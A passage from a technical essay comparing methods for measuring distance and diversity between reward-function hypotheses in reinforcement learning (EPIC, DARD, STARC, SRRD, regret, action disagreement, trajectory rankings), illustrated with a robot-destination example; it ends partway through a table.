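Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives, correlating whole-episode returns and searching for the closest pair of equivalent reward functions. They used a simpler task, in which a point moves along a line, and two reward functions that differed only by shaping. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. Correlating returns gave 0.56, because shaping shifts each episode's return by the potential of its starting state, and the starting states varied. The search gave 0.58, because it didn't find the best match. EPIC is also fast. A rough version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas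 training policies on the five reward functions involved took over four hours.

### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical reward averages over steps from $s'$ to every state in the distribution, including states that the agent could never reach in one move. This is harmless for a reward function written as a formula, but nothing in a trained network's training constrains its output for an impossible step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of such a step in which a home robot teleports across a room.

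Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the states from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent might reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it might reach from $s'$. Shaping cancels as before, and the final distance is again $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The last term still contains some impossible steps, because $S''$ is reached from $s'$ and not from $S'$, but they are at least between nearby states.

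The difference matters for learned rewards. Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in a task where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They trained a reward model by regression on steps from a random policy. Agents trained on this model did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, nearly as large as that of an unrelated reward function. Its DARD distance was 0.03. When they trained the same kind of model on randomly paired states, so that its data included the impossible steps too, the EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which shows that the first model's high EPIC distance came from those steps.

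In a second task, with a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two reward models in the wrong order. It placed a preference-based model slightly closer to the true reward than a regression model (0.165 against 0.182), though agents earned 33 when trained on the preference-based model and 82 when trained on the regression model. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a small margin (0.064 for the preference-based model and 0.050 for the regression model). I wouldn't infer much from the size of a DARD distance on that evidence.

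DARD has its own weakness when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly. Neighbouring steps then have almost the same reward, and since DARD compares them by subtraction, what remains may be mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, where they consider DARD a poor choice.

The two methods also embody different views about what counts as a consequence. Take a reward function that equals the truth on every possible step and is random on impossible ones. DARD gives it a distance of 0 and EPIC gives 0.64. If the dynamics will never change, DARD is right. If a step that is impossible today might become possible after deployment, EPIC's 0.64 is a fair warning. (This is also how EPIC gets a distance of 0.27 between two gridworld reward functions that lead to different routes only if the agent can slip.)

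### STARC: bounds in both directions

Neither canonical form removes next-state redistribution, the third of the changes that preserve the ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues remove it in *STARC*, which stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and defines a whole family of distances. Each member of the family has the same three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace the reward function with a representative that is the same for all reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
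2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure: take a distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise uses the expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Averaging over $S'$, the states that action $a$ might lead to, removes the effect of redistribution. Shaping by $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi$ by $\Phi$ in every state, so the shaping terms cancel. In the robot's one-step choice, the STARC distance with straight-line (Euclidean) lengths is twice the EPIC distance.

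Skalse and colleagues judge a distance $d$ by two properties. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for expected return under $R_1$ and $R_2$, and suppose someone switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. The distance is sound if the loss under $R_1$ is always limited by

$$G_1(\pi_1)-G_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\cdot\big(\max_\pi G_1(\pi)-\min_\pi G_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

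for some constant $U$. It is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for every pair of reward functions, some switch of this kind loses at least $L$ times the same range times the distance. A small distance then guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that serious regret is possible. All STARC distances have both properties, and they are zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike.

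EPIC has neither property. It isn't sound because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even if the agent's choices hardly affect its return. Suppose we add a fourth destination, D, that the robot can't reach, and compare the values (10, 8, 0, 1000) with (0, 2, 10, 1000). The two reward functions rank the reachable destinations in opposite orders, but the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, and with equal coverage the EPIC distance is only 0.009. The EPIC theorem still holds here, but its bound on regret is about 280, while the largest possible regret is 10.

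The earlier two-door example shows that EPIC isn't complete. At even odds, the two hypotheses give the agent no reason to behave differently. But their rewards for the two doors are perfectly negatively correlated, and if those two steps are the only ones covered, the EPIC distance is 1.

EPIC ignores the dynamics, which can help when they change. If the odds on the doors shift to 60:40, the two hypotheses disagree, as EPIC's large distance indicated. A STARC distance of zero holds only for the dynamics used to compute it. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, since one can compute the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will be used, and samples are enough. I think that answer works for a known factory floor but less well for a system whose future environment nobody can sample yet.

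They also tested how well various distances predict regret in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norm (the formula for length). Changing the norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's canonical form, a poor choice of norms cut the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, so the last two steps matter as well. The test somewhat favours STARC, because it measured regret under the same dynamics that STARC had used.

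Estimation is harder in continuous environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to compare the true reward with several others. The distance should be 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 1.4 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites. A shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0. A random reward function came out at 1.38 and the exact opposite at 1.71. The estimates are probably off because they add up absolute differences, so errors can't cancel. The order is right, which is enough for ranking candidates, but reading 0.90 as a real difference would be a serious mistake. It would be prudent to include a shaped copy in any such comparison, to see what distance the estimate gives for an equivalent reward.

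### When the sample misses most steps

A robot that moves one square at a time in a grid of 100 squares can make fewer than 400 different moves, but EPIC averages over steps between all pairs of squares. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, study the case where the missing steps have no reward value at all, as in a fixed dataset. EPIC's standard estimate still divides by the full number of steps, so shaping no longer cancels. In an example with eight states, they shaped one reward function in 1,000 random ways and computed the canonical reward for the same step each time. This reward should not vary, but its standard deviation rose from 0 with every step present to 2.8 with a third of them missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

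The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) starts from averages over steps that the data are likely to contain. These averages leave behind the average potentials of four sets of states. SRRD cancels these potentials by adding four more reward terms, one starting from each set. The new terms end in two further sets of states, whose average potentials each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel too.

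Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the error from leftover shaping is a third as large for SRRD as for EPIC, and half as large as for DARD. The comparison with DARD is less impressive than it sounds, because they divide each error by the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms to DARD's four, which accounts for the whole factor of two.

The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 grids, SRRD approached the correct distance of zero between equivalent reward functions with far fewer samples than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation without canonicalisation. Another experiment tested whether the distances could identify which agent had produced a given reward function, by finding its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in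 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than DARD in 24. In a simulated drone battle, for instance, accuracy on one type of learned reward was 78% with SRRD, 65% with DARD and 64% with EPIC.

They left STARC out of these tests because they said calculating expected returns takes too much compute, so it is unclear which of the two does better on sparse data.

### From pairwise distance to spread

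*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC mainly for cases where the true reward is available for comparison. For an ensemble, we usually have no such reference, only a distance between each pair of members, and we want to combine these distances into a single measure of how varied the members are. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) includes EPIC distances in its training objective, so it is important that the measure rewards the right kind of variation.

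The mean distance, the obvious measure of an ensemble's diversity, has two faults. First, it can fall when we add a redundant hypothesis. For H1 to H4, with all destinations covered, the mean is 0.46, but it rises to 0.60 if we drop H2, which never changes what the robot does. Second, the mean favours extremes. Two copies of H1 and two copies of its exact opposite have a mean distance of 0.67, higher than our four hypotheses, although they contain only two different behaviours. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows the same effect for 16 points in a square, where the mean distance is highest with four points at each corner.

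Clustering avoids this by grouping hypotheses that are close together. Gleave and colleagues suggest it for learned reward models, and argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods agree. That seems right if the methods or the data are truly different, but agreement is weak support if every member learned from the same evidence, because they may all be wrong in the same way. Clustering also needs a distance threshold. At 0.1, the robot's hypotheses form three clusters: H1 with H2, H3 alone and H4 alone. At 0.3, H4 joins H1's cluster, even though H1 and H4 send the robot to different places.

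Counting the distinct equivalence classes gives three, and in theory needs no threshold. But estimated distances are almost never exactly zero. With the Reacher estimates, a reward function and its shaped copy would count as two classes, and an ensemble of five reward functions would nearly always count as five.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) offers a softer count by turning a table of similarities into an effective number of different items. If we use the correlation itself as the similarity, a reward function and its opposite count as one item, since each is a multiple of the other. Using $(1+\rho)/2$ instead fixes this. The robot's four hypotheses then score about 1.7, because H1, H2 and H4 are so similar that together they count as little more than one.

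Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for any measure of spread over a fixed number of items:

- It should rise whenever some distance rises and none falls.
- It should fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item.
- It should change continuously with the distances.

None of the 14 existing measures checked meets all three requirements. The mean distance fails on duplicates, a count of distinct items ignores how far apart they are, and the Vendi Score can fall when an item moves away from all the others.

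They did construct measures that pass. One takes the largest product of pairwise distances among groups of each size, from two upwards, and adds up these products. A group with a duplicate has a product of zero. The computation becomes infeasible for large sets, but an ensemble of five has only 26 groups to check.

Even so, the three requirements don't settle which ensemble is more diverse. By this measure, the robot's four hypotheses score 0.99, and two copies each of H1 and its opposite score 1.00. Replacing each product with the geometric mean of the distances still meets the requirements, but the scores become 1.36 and 1.00. Which measure is better depends on whether we care more about a third kind of behaviour or about the largest possible conflict.

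For larger ensembles, Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, offer a measure that meets the same requirements and has a fast approximation, provided that the distances are straight-line distances between points. EPIC distances qualify, because each is half the straight-line distance between two standardised reward functions. The method surrounds each point with a solid of volume 1 and takes the volume of their union, so overlapping hypotheses share most of their volume. Two hypotheses at distance $r$ have a score of

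$$1+\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the distance at which they begin to count as separate. With $\sigma=0.25$, H1 and H4 count as 1.35 hypotheses, and H1 and H3 as 1.83. With $\sigma=1$, the figures drop to 1.09 and 1.35. The choice of $\sigma$ is a judgement about how large a difference in reward has to be before it matters, and the geometry can't supply it.

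## Measuring disagreement between policies

The most direct way to test whether a difference in reward matters is to compute an optimal policy for each hypothesis and compare what the policies do. We can count the differences or measure how much reward is lost because of them, and the two methods often lead to different conclusions.

### Counting different choices

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, needed a measure of how much a policy changes during training, and theirs works equally well for two hypotheses. In a single state $s$, it is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy's choice into the other's:

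$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big|$$

If both policies are deterministic, $W$ is 0 in states where they choose the same action and 1 where they don't. The overall action disagreement is a weighted average of $W$ over states, with weights chosen by the evaluator. Uniform weights include states that no agent will ever enter, which weights based on visits would exclude.

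A second measure compares where the agents go. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$:

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

The visit-frequency distance $D$ is half the sum of $|d_\pi(s)-d_{\pi'}(s)|$ over all states, so it also runs from 0 to 1. When rewards depend only on the state, expected return is the sum of rewards weighted by visits, so the two policies' returns can differ by at most

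$$\frac{D\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

under any such reward function with values between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. A small visit distance is therefore reassuring whichever hypothesis is true. A large one may be harmless, because the two sets of states may be equally good.

The two measures can give very different values when an early action determines which states a policy visits later. Suppose a robot turns left or right on its first step and then stays in that wing of the building for good, and two policies differ only in that turn. With a discount of 0.99, the first step carries 1% of the weight, so the action disagreement is 0.01 and the visit distance is 0.99. The visit distance is the better description if one wing has a charger and the other has an open staircase, but the action disagreement is better if the wings are mirror images. Neither measure can distinguish these cases,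 because neither uses the rewards.

For the same reason, neither measure distinguishes small mistakes from large ones. When all three destinations are open, the robot goes to A under H1, H2 and H3, and to B under H4. H4's disagreement with each of the others on the choice of destination is therefore 1, even though a trip to B is nearly as good as a trip to A under H1 and worthless under H3.

### What each policy would lose under the other hypothesis

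Regret puts a price on the difference. Let $\pi_i$ be an optimal policy for hypothesis $i$, $G_i$ the expected return under that hypothesis, and $\Delta_i$ the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get under it. The normalised regret, averaged over both directions, is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{G_i(\pi_i)-G_i(\pi_j)}{\Delta_i}+\frac{G_j(\pi_j)-G_j(\pi_i)}{\Delta_j}\right)$$

Dividing by the range makes H1 and H2 equivalent, as they should be. The table shows each regret before averaging, divided by the range of that row's hypothesis.

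| Regret measured by | Policy for H1 (A) | Policy for H2 (A) | Policy for H3 (A) | Policy for H4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| H2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| H3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If H1 is true, a robot that optimises H4 loses 2 of a possible 10. If H3 is true, the same trip to B loses all 10. Averaged over both directions, the regret is 0 for H1 and H3, 0.2 for H1 and H4, and 0.6 for H3 and H4. The 0.6 is the average of 1 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, so both numbers are worth keeping when one mistake would be much worse than the other.

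Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use a ratio instead. They take the path that is optimal under one set of weights and divide its cost under another set by the lowest cost possible under that other set. They then swap the two sets, compute the ratio again, and add the two ratios. This works when costs are positive, but a reward can be zero or negative, so the difference divided by the range is safer here. In a driving simulation, they compared 3,000 random weight vectors with the weights of a simulated user. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but many different weights led to nearly the same path, and the errors in the paths fell into a few clumps even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

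The averaged regret is not a pseudometric because it violates the triangle inequality. H1 and H3 are at distance zero, but one is 0.2 from H4 and the other is 0.6, which is more than 0 + 0.2. This is a problem for clustering because the distance between H4 and a cluster containing H1 and H3 depends on which of the two represents the cluster.

The failure comes from looking only at optimal policies. Comparing H1 with H3 uses only trips to A, where they agree. Their very different values for B have no effect until H4 is included, because its optimal policy goes to B. Action disagreement can fail in the same way if the state weights come from the two policies being compared, because a difference in a wing that neither policy enters doesn't count until a third policy enters it. Fixed state weights prevent this.

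For regret, the remedy is to compare all policies, as STARC's bounds do, and find the largest loss under one hypothesis from any switch between policies that doesn't lower the return under the other. For H1 and H3 this loss is 0.96. It comes from switching from a policy that goes to A 80% of the time and to B otherwise, to one that always goes to C. Both policies are worth 8 under H3, but under H1 the return drops from 9.6 to 0. The largest loss is 0.36 for H1 and H4, and 1 for H3 and H4, so the three values satisfy the triangle inequality. In general the inequality can still fail, but only by a constant factor in a given environment, because worst-case regret stays within constant factors of a STARC distance.

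If A will always be open and training reliably finds the optimum, however, 0.96 is a false alarm.

### Uncertainty about which policy is better

With a posterior, there is no need to compare hypotheses in pairs. Lindner and colleagues take a set of policies that might be optimal and look for the two whose difference in return is most uncertain:

$$\pi_1,\pi_2\in\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}\;H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\mid\text{data}\big)$$

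Here $\hat G(\pi)$ is the system's belief about a policy's return, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For the Gaussian reward models used in the exact version of the method, the pair of policies with the highest entropy also has the highest variance. Rewards in states that both policies visit equally often cancel out of the difference in returns, so uncertainty about them doesn't affect the comparison.

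In the robot example, either going to A or going to B might be optimal. The advantage of A over B is 2, 4, 10 and −2 under H1 to H4. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the mean advantage is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 4.3. The standard deviation mixes doubt about which policy is better with doubt about how much better it is, so scale can distort it. If H2 were H1 multiplied by 100 instead of 2, the standard deviation would be 85, although H2 would still send the robot to A. Dividing each hypothesis by its range first avoids this problem.

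### Ranking a shared set of trajectories

The measures so far need a policy for each hypothesis. A cheaper approach is to collect one set of trajectories (paths of states and actions), score them all under every hypothesis, and compare the rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for agreement between rankings:

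$$\tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the numbers tied in only one ranking. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Muslimani and colleagues mainly compare a reward function with a person's ranking, but the formula works for any two reward functions. In their study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners tried to choose reward functions that train good policies, and access to this score raised their success rate by 41%.

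With one trip to each destination, H1 scores 1 with H2 and 1/3 with both H3 and H4. The ranking therefore separates H1 from H3, which the regret between optimal policies does not. But swapping A and B, which are 2 apart under H1, lowers the score as much as swapping B and C, which are 8 apart.

Including gambles in the set recovers some information about how much better or worse one outcome is than another. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes 10% of the time and otherwise drives safely is worth 4, so it ranks above staying parked. If a crash were worth −100, the same policy would be worth −1 and rank below staying parked, even though the order of the three basic outcomes would be the same.

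Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, use shared trajectories differently. Their ρ-projection starts from an expert's trajectory $\tau$ and a set $F(\tau)$ of randomly sampled trajectories with the same starting state and length. For a hypothesis with parameters $\theta$, it gives the number

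$$\rho_\tau(\theta)=\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\exp R_\theta(\tau)+\sum_{\tau'\in F(\tau)}\exp R_\theta(\tau')}$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the discounted reward of the whole trajectory. This is the chance that a noisy expert, choosing among just these trajectories, would pick the one in the demonstration. With $K$ expert trajectories, each hypothesis becomes a list of $K$ numbers, and the straight-line distance between two lists measures how far apart the hypotheses are.

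Potential shaping almost cancels when the trajectories are long, because it adds nearly the same amount to every trajectory's reward and so multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by nearly the same factor. If all the trajectories also end in the same state, it cancels at any length.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the projection to search for reward functions that explain an expert's behaviour. Testing a candidate takes a lot of computation because it requires solving for the optimal policy, so their search uses the results for nearby candidates to predict how well an untested one will fit. Its success depends on how the distance between candidates is defined. The table gives the average number of iterations needed to match the expert's return, with the share of successful runs in brackets.

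| Environment | Distance between parameters | Distance after ρ-projection | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 30.0 (50%) | 16.0 (70%) | 630.5 (80%) |
| Road network | 9.5 (80%) | 2.0 (100%) | 98 (80%) |
| Maze | 28.0 (20%) | 51.4 (80%) | Not applicable |

Results varied widely between runs (the projection's gridworld figure is 16.0 ± 15.6), but the projection had a higher success rate than parameter distance in all three environments.

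The projection is still a poor measure of what a robot would do next. With a trip to A as the demonstration and trips to B and C as the alternatives, it gives 0.88 for H1, 0.98 for H2, 0.88 for H3 and 0.12 for H4. It separates H1 from H2, although they always lead to the same choices, and puts H1 and H3 at the same point. That makes sense for the search, which uses only how well each hypothesis explains the demonstrations. Adding a trip to B as a second demonstration separates H1 from H3 by 0.12, but H1 and H2 are then further apart, at 0.14.

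A later experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues shows the practical risk. A simulated robot arm had to bring its gripper to a target. As the search went on, the arm's success rate rose and then fell, because the search found reward functions that fitted the demonstrations better but gave full reward anywhere within a large sphere around the target.

### Ties and cheap disagreements

Suppose a fifth hypothesis, H5, assigns the destinations rewards of (10, 10, 0). Two robots that both optimise H5 may go to different places, so the action disagreement between H5 and itself can be 1. A fixed tie-breaking rule prevents this, but the result then depends on the rule. If ties go to A, H5 looks identical to H1, and if they go to B, it looks identical to H4.

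It is better to compare the sets of optimal policies. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) does this, defining a robot as exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward function is also optimal for the person's. Alignment in one direction does not imply alignment in the other. A robot with H1 is aligned with a person whose values are H5, because going to A is fine by that person, but a robot with H5 is not aligned with a person whose values are H1, because it might go to B.

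If a single number is necessary, one option is to assume that the robot picks at random among tied actions. The disagreement between H5 and itself is then 0, and between H1 and H5 it is 0.5. Under H1, the regret of H5's policy is 0.1 on average and 0.2 if the robot picks the worse action. The 0.2 figure is safer to use if nobody knows how the robot will break ties. The all-zero reward function still needs a separate convention, because normalised regret divides by its range, which is zero.

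Near-ties cause a similar problem. For the earlier pair (10, 9.99, 0) and (9.99, 10, 0), the action disagreement is 1 and the ranking score is 1/3, the same as for H1 and H3, but the normalised regret is only 0.001. Lindner and colleagues argue for measuring differences in return rather than uncertainty about the optimal policy, because it hardly matters which of several about equally good policies is best. Brown and colleagues allow for near-ties by calling a policy ε-aligned if it loses at most ε from any state. This tolerance has to be in the units of one reward function, so for comparing hypotheses it is easier to set it as a share of each one's range.

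Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who found that equally good actions can stall a learner that seeks out uncertain actions, use a measure that handles ties state by state. The immediate regret of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))$$

where $V^*(s)$, the best possible return from $s$, is the $Q^*$ of the best action. The immediate regret is zero for a tied action and small for a near-tie. It also handles the early turn, because $Q^*$ includes everything that follows: if the left wing is worth 50 less than the right, turning left has an immediate regret of 50.

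Small regrets can still accumulate. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an immediate regret of 0.01 at every step adds up to a total of 1. The total stays below $\varepsilon$ if the immediate regret in every state is below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$.

### When training noise looks like disagreement

All the policy measures assume an optimal policy, but in large environments an agent has only the policy its training produced. Gleave and colleagues warn that a reward function can match a person's preferences perfectly and still look bad because the training algorithm failed to optimise it.

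The noise can be large. Schaul and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and found that, in a typical run, a single training update changed the top-rated action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Even after the agents' scores had levelled off, each update changed the action in about 5% of states. Small gaps between action values seem to be part of the explanation, because the changes became less frequent with a learning method that widens the gaps. These policies shared a reward function and were one update apart, so if two ensemble members disagree on the action in 5% or 10% of states, that is no evidence that their rewards differ.

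Regret is less sensitive to near-ties, but a negative value means that training fell short, because no policy can beat an optimal one. This happened in PointMaze with the wall moved, where agents trained on the preference model beat agents trained on the true reward by about 1.6, measured by the true reward. The regression model's shortfall of 0.3 in the original maze is too small by comparison to be good evidence of a difference in goals.

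One control is to train several policies on each hypothesis and check whether policies for different hypotheses differ more than policies for the same one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a design suited to this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned reward functions from synthetic comparisons in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, then froze each one and trained five new agents on it from scratch. Giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved its own return, but the new agents scored worse on the true reward. They suspect that the comparisons then came mostly from good runs, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements of an untrained agent.

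A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues rules out training noise, because the environment was small enough to solve for the new policies directly. An agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. With a single learned reward function, some new policies did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The learned rewards were sometimes falsely high in the outer room, which the original agent had rarely visited. As with AIRL in PointMaze, the original policy is a poor guide to what a new agent would learn, so a comparison of hypotheses should use new policies.

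The measured disagreement also depends on how the policies are optimised. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the algorithm, the network and the amount of compute among the choices that might change how good a reward model looks, and notes that nobody knows which matter most. Using the same settings for every hypothesis makes the comparison fairer, but two equivalent reward functions may still look different if one is harder to optimise.

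### Trained policies or a shared pool

An ensemble of five, with three training runs for each member, needs 15 trained policies. Computing the regret table then takes little extra compute, because one set of trajectories from each policy is enough to score that policy under every hypothesis. A posterior with 1,000 samples would need 3,000 policies, which is too many to train for most tasks.

Some shortcuts reduce the amount of optimisation without eliminating it. Lindner and colleagues update their candidate policies only at intervals, and start each new round of training from the previous candidates. Wilde and colleagues sample a set of weights in advance and compute the optimal path for each, so they can find the largest regret by searching through a list.

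Using a shared pool of trajectories takes even less compute, since it needs no training for each hypothesis, but it can make hypotheses look too similar or too different, as the choice of coverage did for H1 and H3. If two hypotheses share a shaping term that is very large at some starting states, their returns will be almost perfectly correlated whatever else they reward. Comparing only trajectories that start in the same state avoids this if the trajectories are long or also end in the same state.

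Even with a fixed start, the choice of episodes can change the conclusion. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between rewards by correlating their returns over whole episodes. On episodes from a random policy, the distance from the true reward was 0.025 for the preference model and 0.549 for the states-only AIRL model, and agents trained on the AIRL model performed much worse. On episodes from an expert, the distances were 0.360 and 0.523, so the gap between the two models was much smaller.

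A fixed pool can also miss a trap like the one in Mirage, because it isn't built by an optimiser searching for high reward. A sensible compromise is to train policies for a few hypotheses that look different, add their trajectories to the pool, and score all hypotheses on the larger pool. This would reveal a trap if one of the trained policies found it.

The results of both approaches apply only to the environments in which the agents acted. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes relative reward, the share of the best possible reward that a learned hypothesis obtains, as "not global" because it depends on the scenarios used. The normalised regret for H1 and H3 also depends on the environment, since it is 0 while A is open and 1 once A closes.

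## The argument for measuring behaviour, and which environments count

The case for measuring diversity by behaviour rests on three premises:

1. Reward hypotheses matter through the actions they lead to.
2. Equivalent hypotheses lead to the same actions wherever the agent will be used.
3. Human attention is scarce.

If all three premises hold, a learner should devote its ensemble members and questions to reward differences that change the agent's actions. Each premise is open to objection, and the one about where the agent will be used is the hardest to defend.

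### Rewards that people read, combine or reuse

Some people want the reward function itself, rather than a policy derived from it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) mention a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who wants to know what a website's visitors value.

People who read reward functions would rarely care about the differences that a behavioural measure ignores. For example, subtracting 1 from the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which Amin and Singh regard as the same incentives in different units. Shaping causes more trouble because a large potential can hide what a reward function rewards, so it makes sense to canonicalise the function before reading it. Grouping hypotheses by behaviour can also save the reader work. Gleave and colleagues suggest that,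 because of EPIC's regret bound, what someone learns by inspecting one reward model gives some guarantee about the others in its cluster.

A better objection is that rewards can be combined. Suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for going to B. H1 becomes (10, 11, 0) and H2 becomes (20, 19, 0), so the robot now goes to B under H1 and to A under H2, even though the two hypotheses led to the same choices in every environment before the bonus. Scale matters in the same way when a system averages several hypotheses. The premise still holds, because the difference matters only when it changes an action, but the comparison has to include the rewards that someone might add.

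People also reuse reward functions in new environments. This still concerns what the agent does, so it is part of the question of where the agent will be used.

### Is attention really the bottleneck?

Comparing behaviour takes computation because it requires solving for the policy each reward hypothesis produces. If computing time cost more than people's time, it might be better to ask people about every difference between the hypotheses.

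In robotics, by contrast, it is usually easier to change the environment than to collect another demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, while each demonstration needs a skilled operator. For each demonstration, their learner chooses the environment that it estimates would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for acting well in the available environments. With 100 random mazes to choose from, its loss in the worst maze was as low after 20 demonstrations as it was after 100 for a learner that took the mazes in turn.

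Surprisingly, it often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The simulated expert was noisily rational, so it wandered at random in an open maze with every goal walled off. This random movement showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

Choosing environments carefully saved nothing when all the available ones gave the same information about the reward. Limited attention is therefore a reason to look for informative differences between the available environments only if such differences exist.

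### Distance relative to a set of environments

Nobody knows exactly where an agent will be used. In the robot example, tests with A open cannot distinguish H1 from H3, even though the two lead to different choices once A closes.

A similar failure can occur even when the agent can reach the same places. Gleave and colleagues wrote two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. If the floor is slippery, the optimal policy for Cliff moves to the top row despite a penalty of 1, because a slip from the middle row could incur a penalty of 4. In a simplified version with one detour and one possible fall, the detour is worthwhile once the chance of falling exceeds 25%. No test on a dry floor would reveal the difference between the reward functions, but EPIC does, giving the distance of 0.27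 mentioned earlier.

We can make the dependence explicit by defining the distance relative to a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments:

$$D_{\mathcal{E}}(R_1,R_2)=\max_{E\in\mathcal{E}} d_E(R_1,R_2)$$

Here $d_E$ is any measure of how differently the agent would behave in environment $E$. The table uses regret, averaged over both directions.

| Pair | All destinations open | A closed | Maximum over both |
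|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 and H3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| H1 and H4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| H3 and H4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These figures divide each regret by the hypothesis's range over the whole set of environments. The earlier figure of 1 for H1 and H3 with A closed came from dividing by the range in that environment alone, which becomes a problem as the set grows. If C closes instead, A and B are only 2 apart under H1, so H4's choice of B would have a regret of 2 out of a range of 2, putting H1 and H4 at distance 1. A large enough set would contain an environment like this for almost any pair of hypotheses.

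Taking the maximum is also a choice. If A closes on only 1% of days, a weighted average puts H1 and H3 0.008 apart and H1 and H4 0.198 apart, which reverses the order the maximum gives. The average suits a delivery robot whose mistakes are minor and frequent, but the maximum is better when a single trip to C would be a disaster.

Adding environments to the set can separate more hypotheses but never fewer.

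| Environments in the set | Differences that never affect the agent's choices | Separates H1 from H3? | Separates H1 from H2? |
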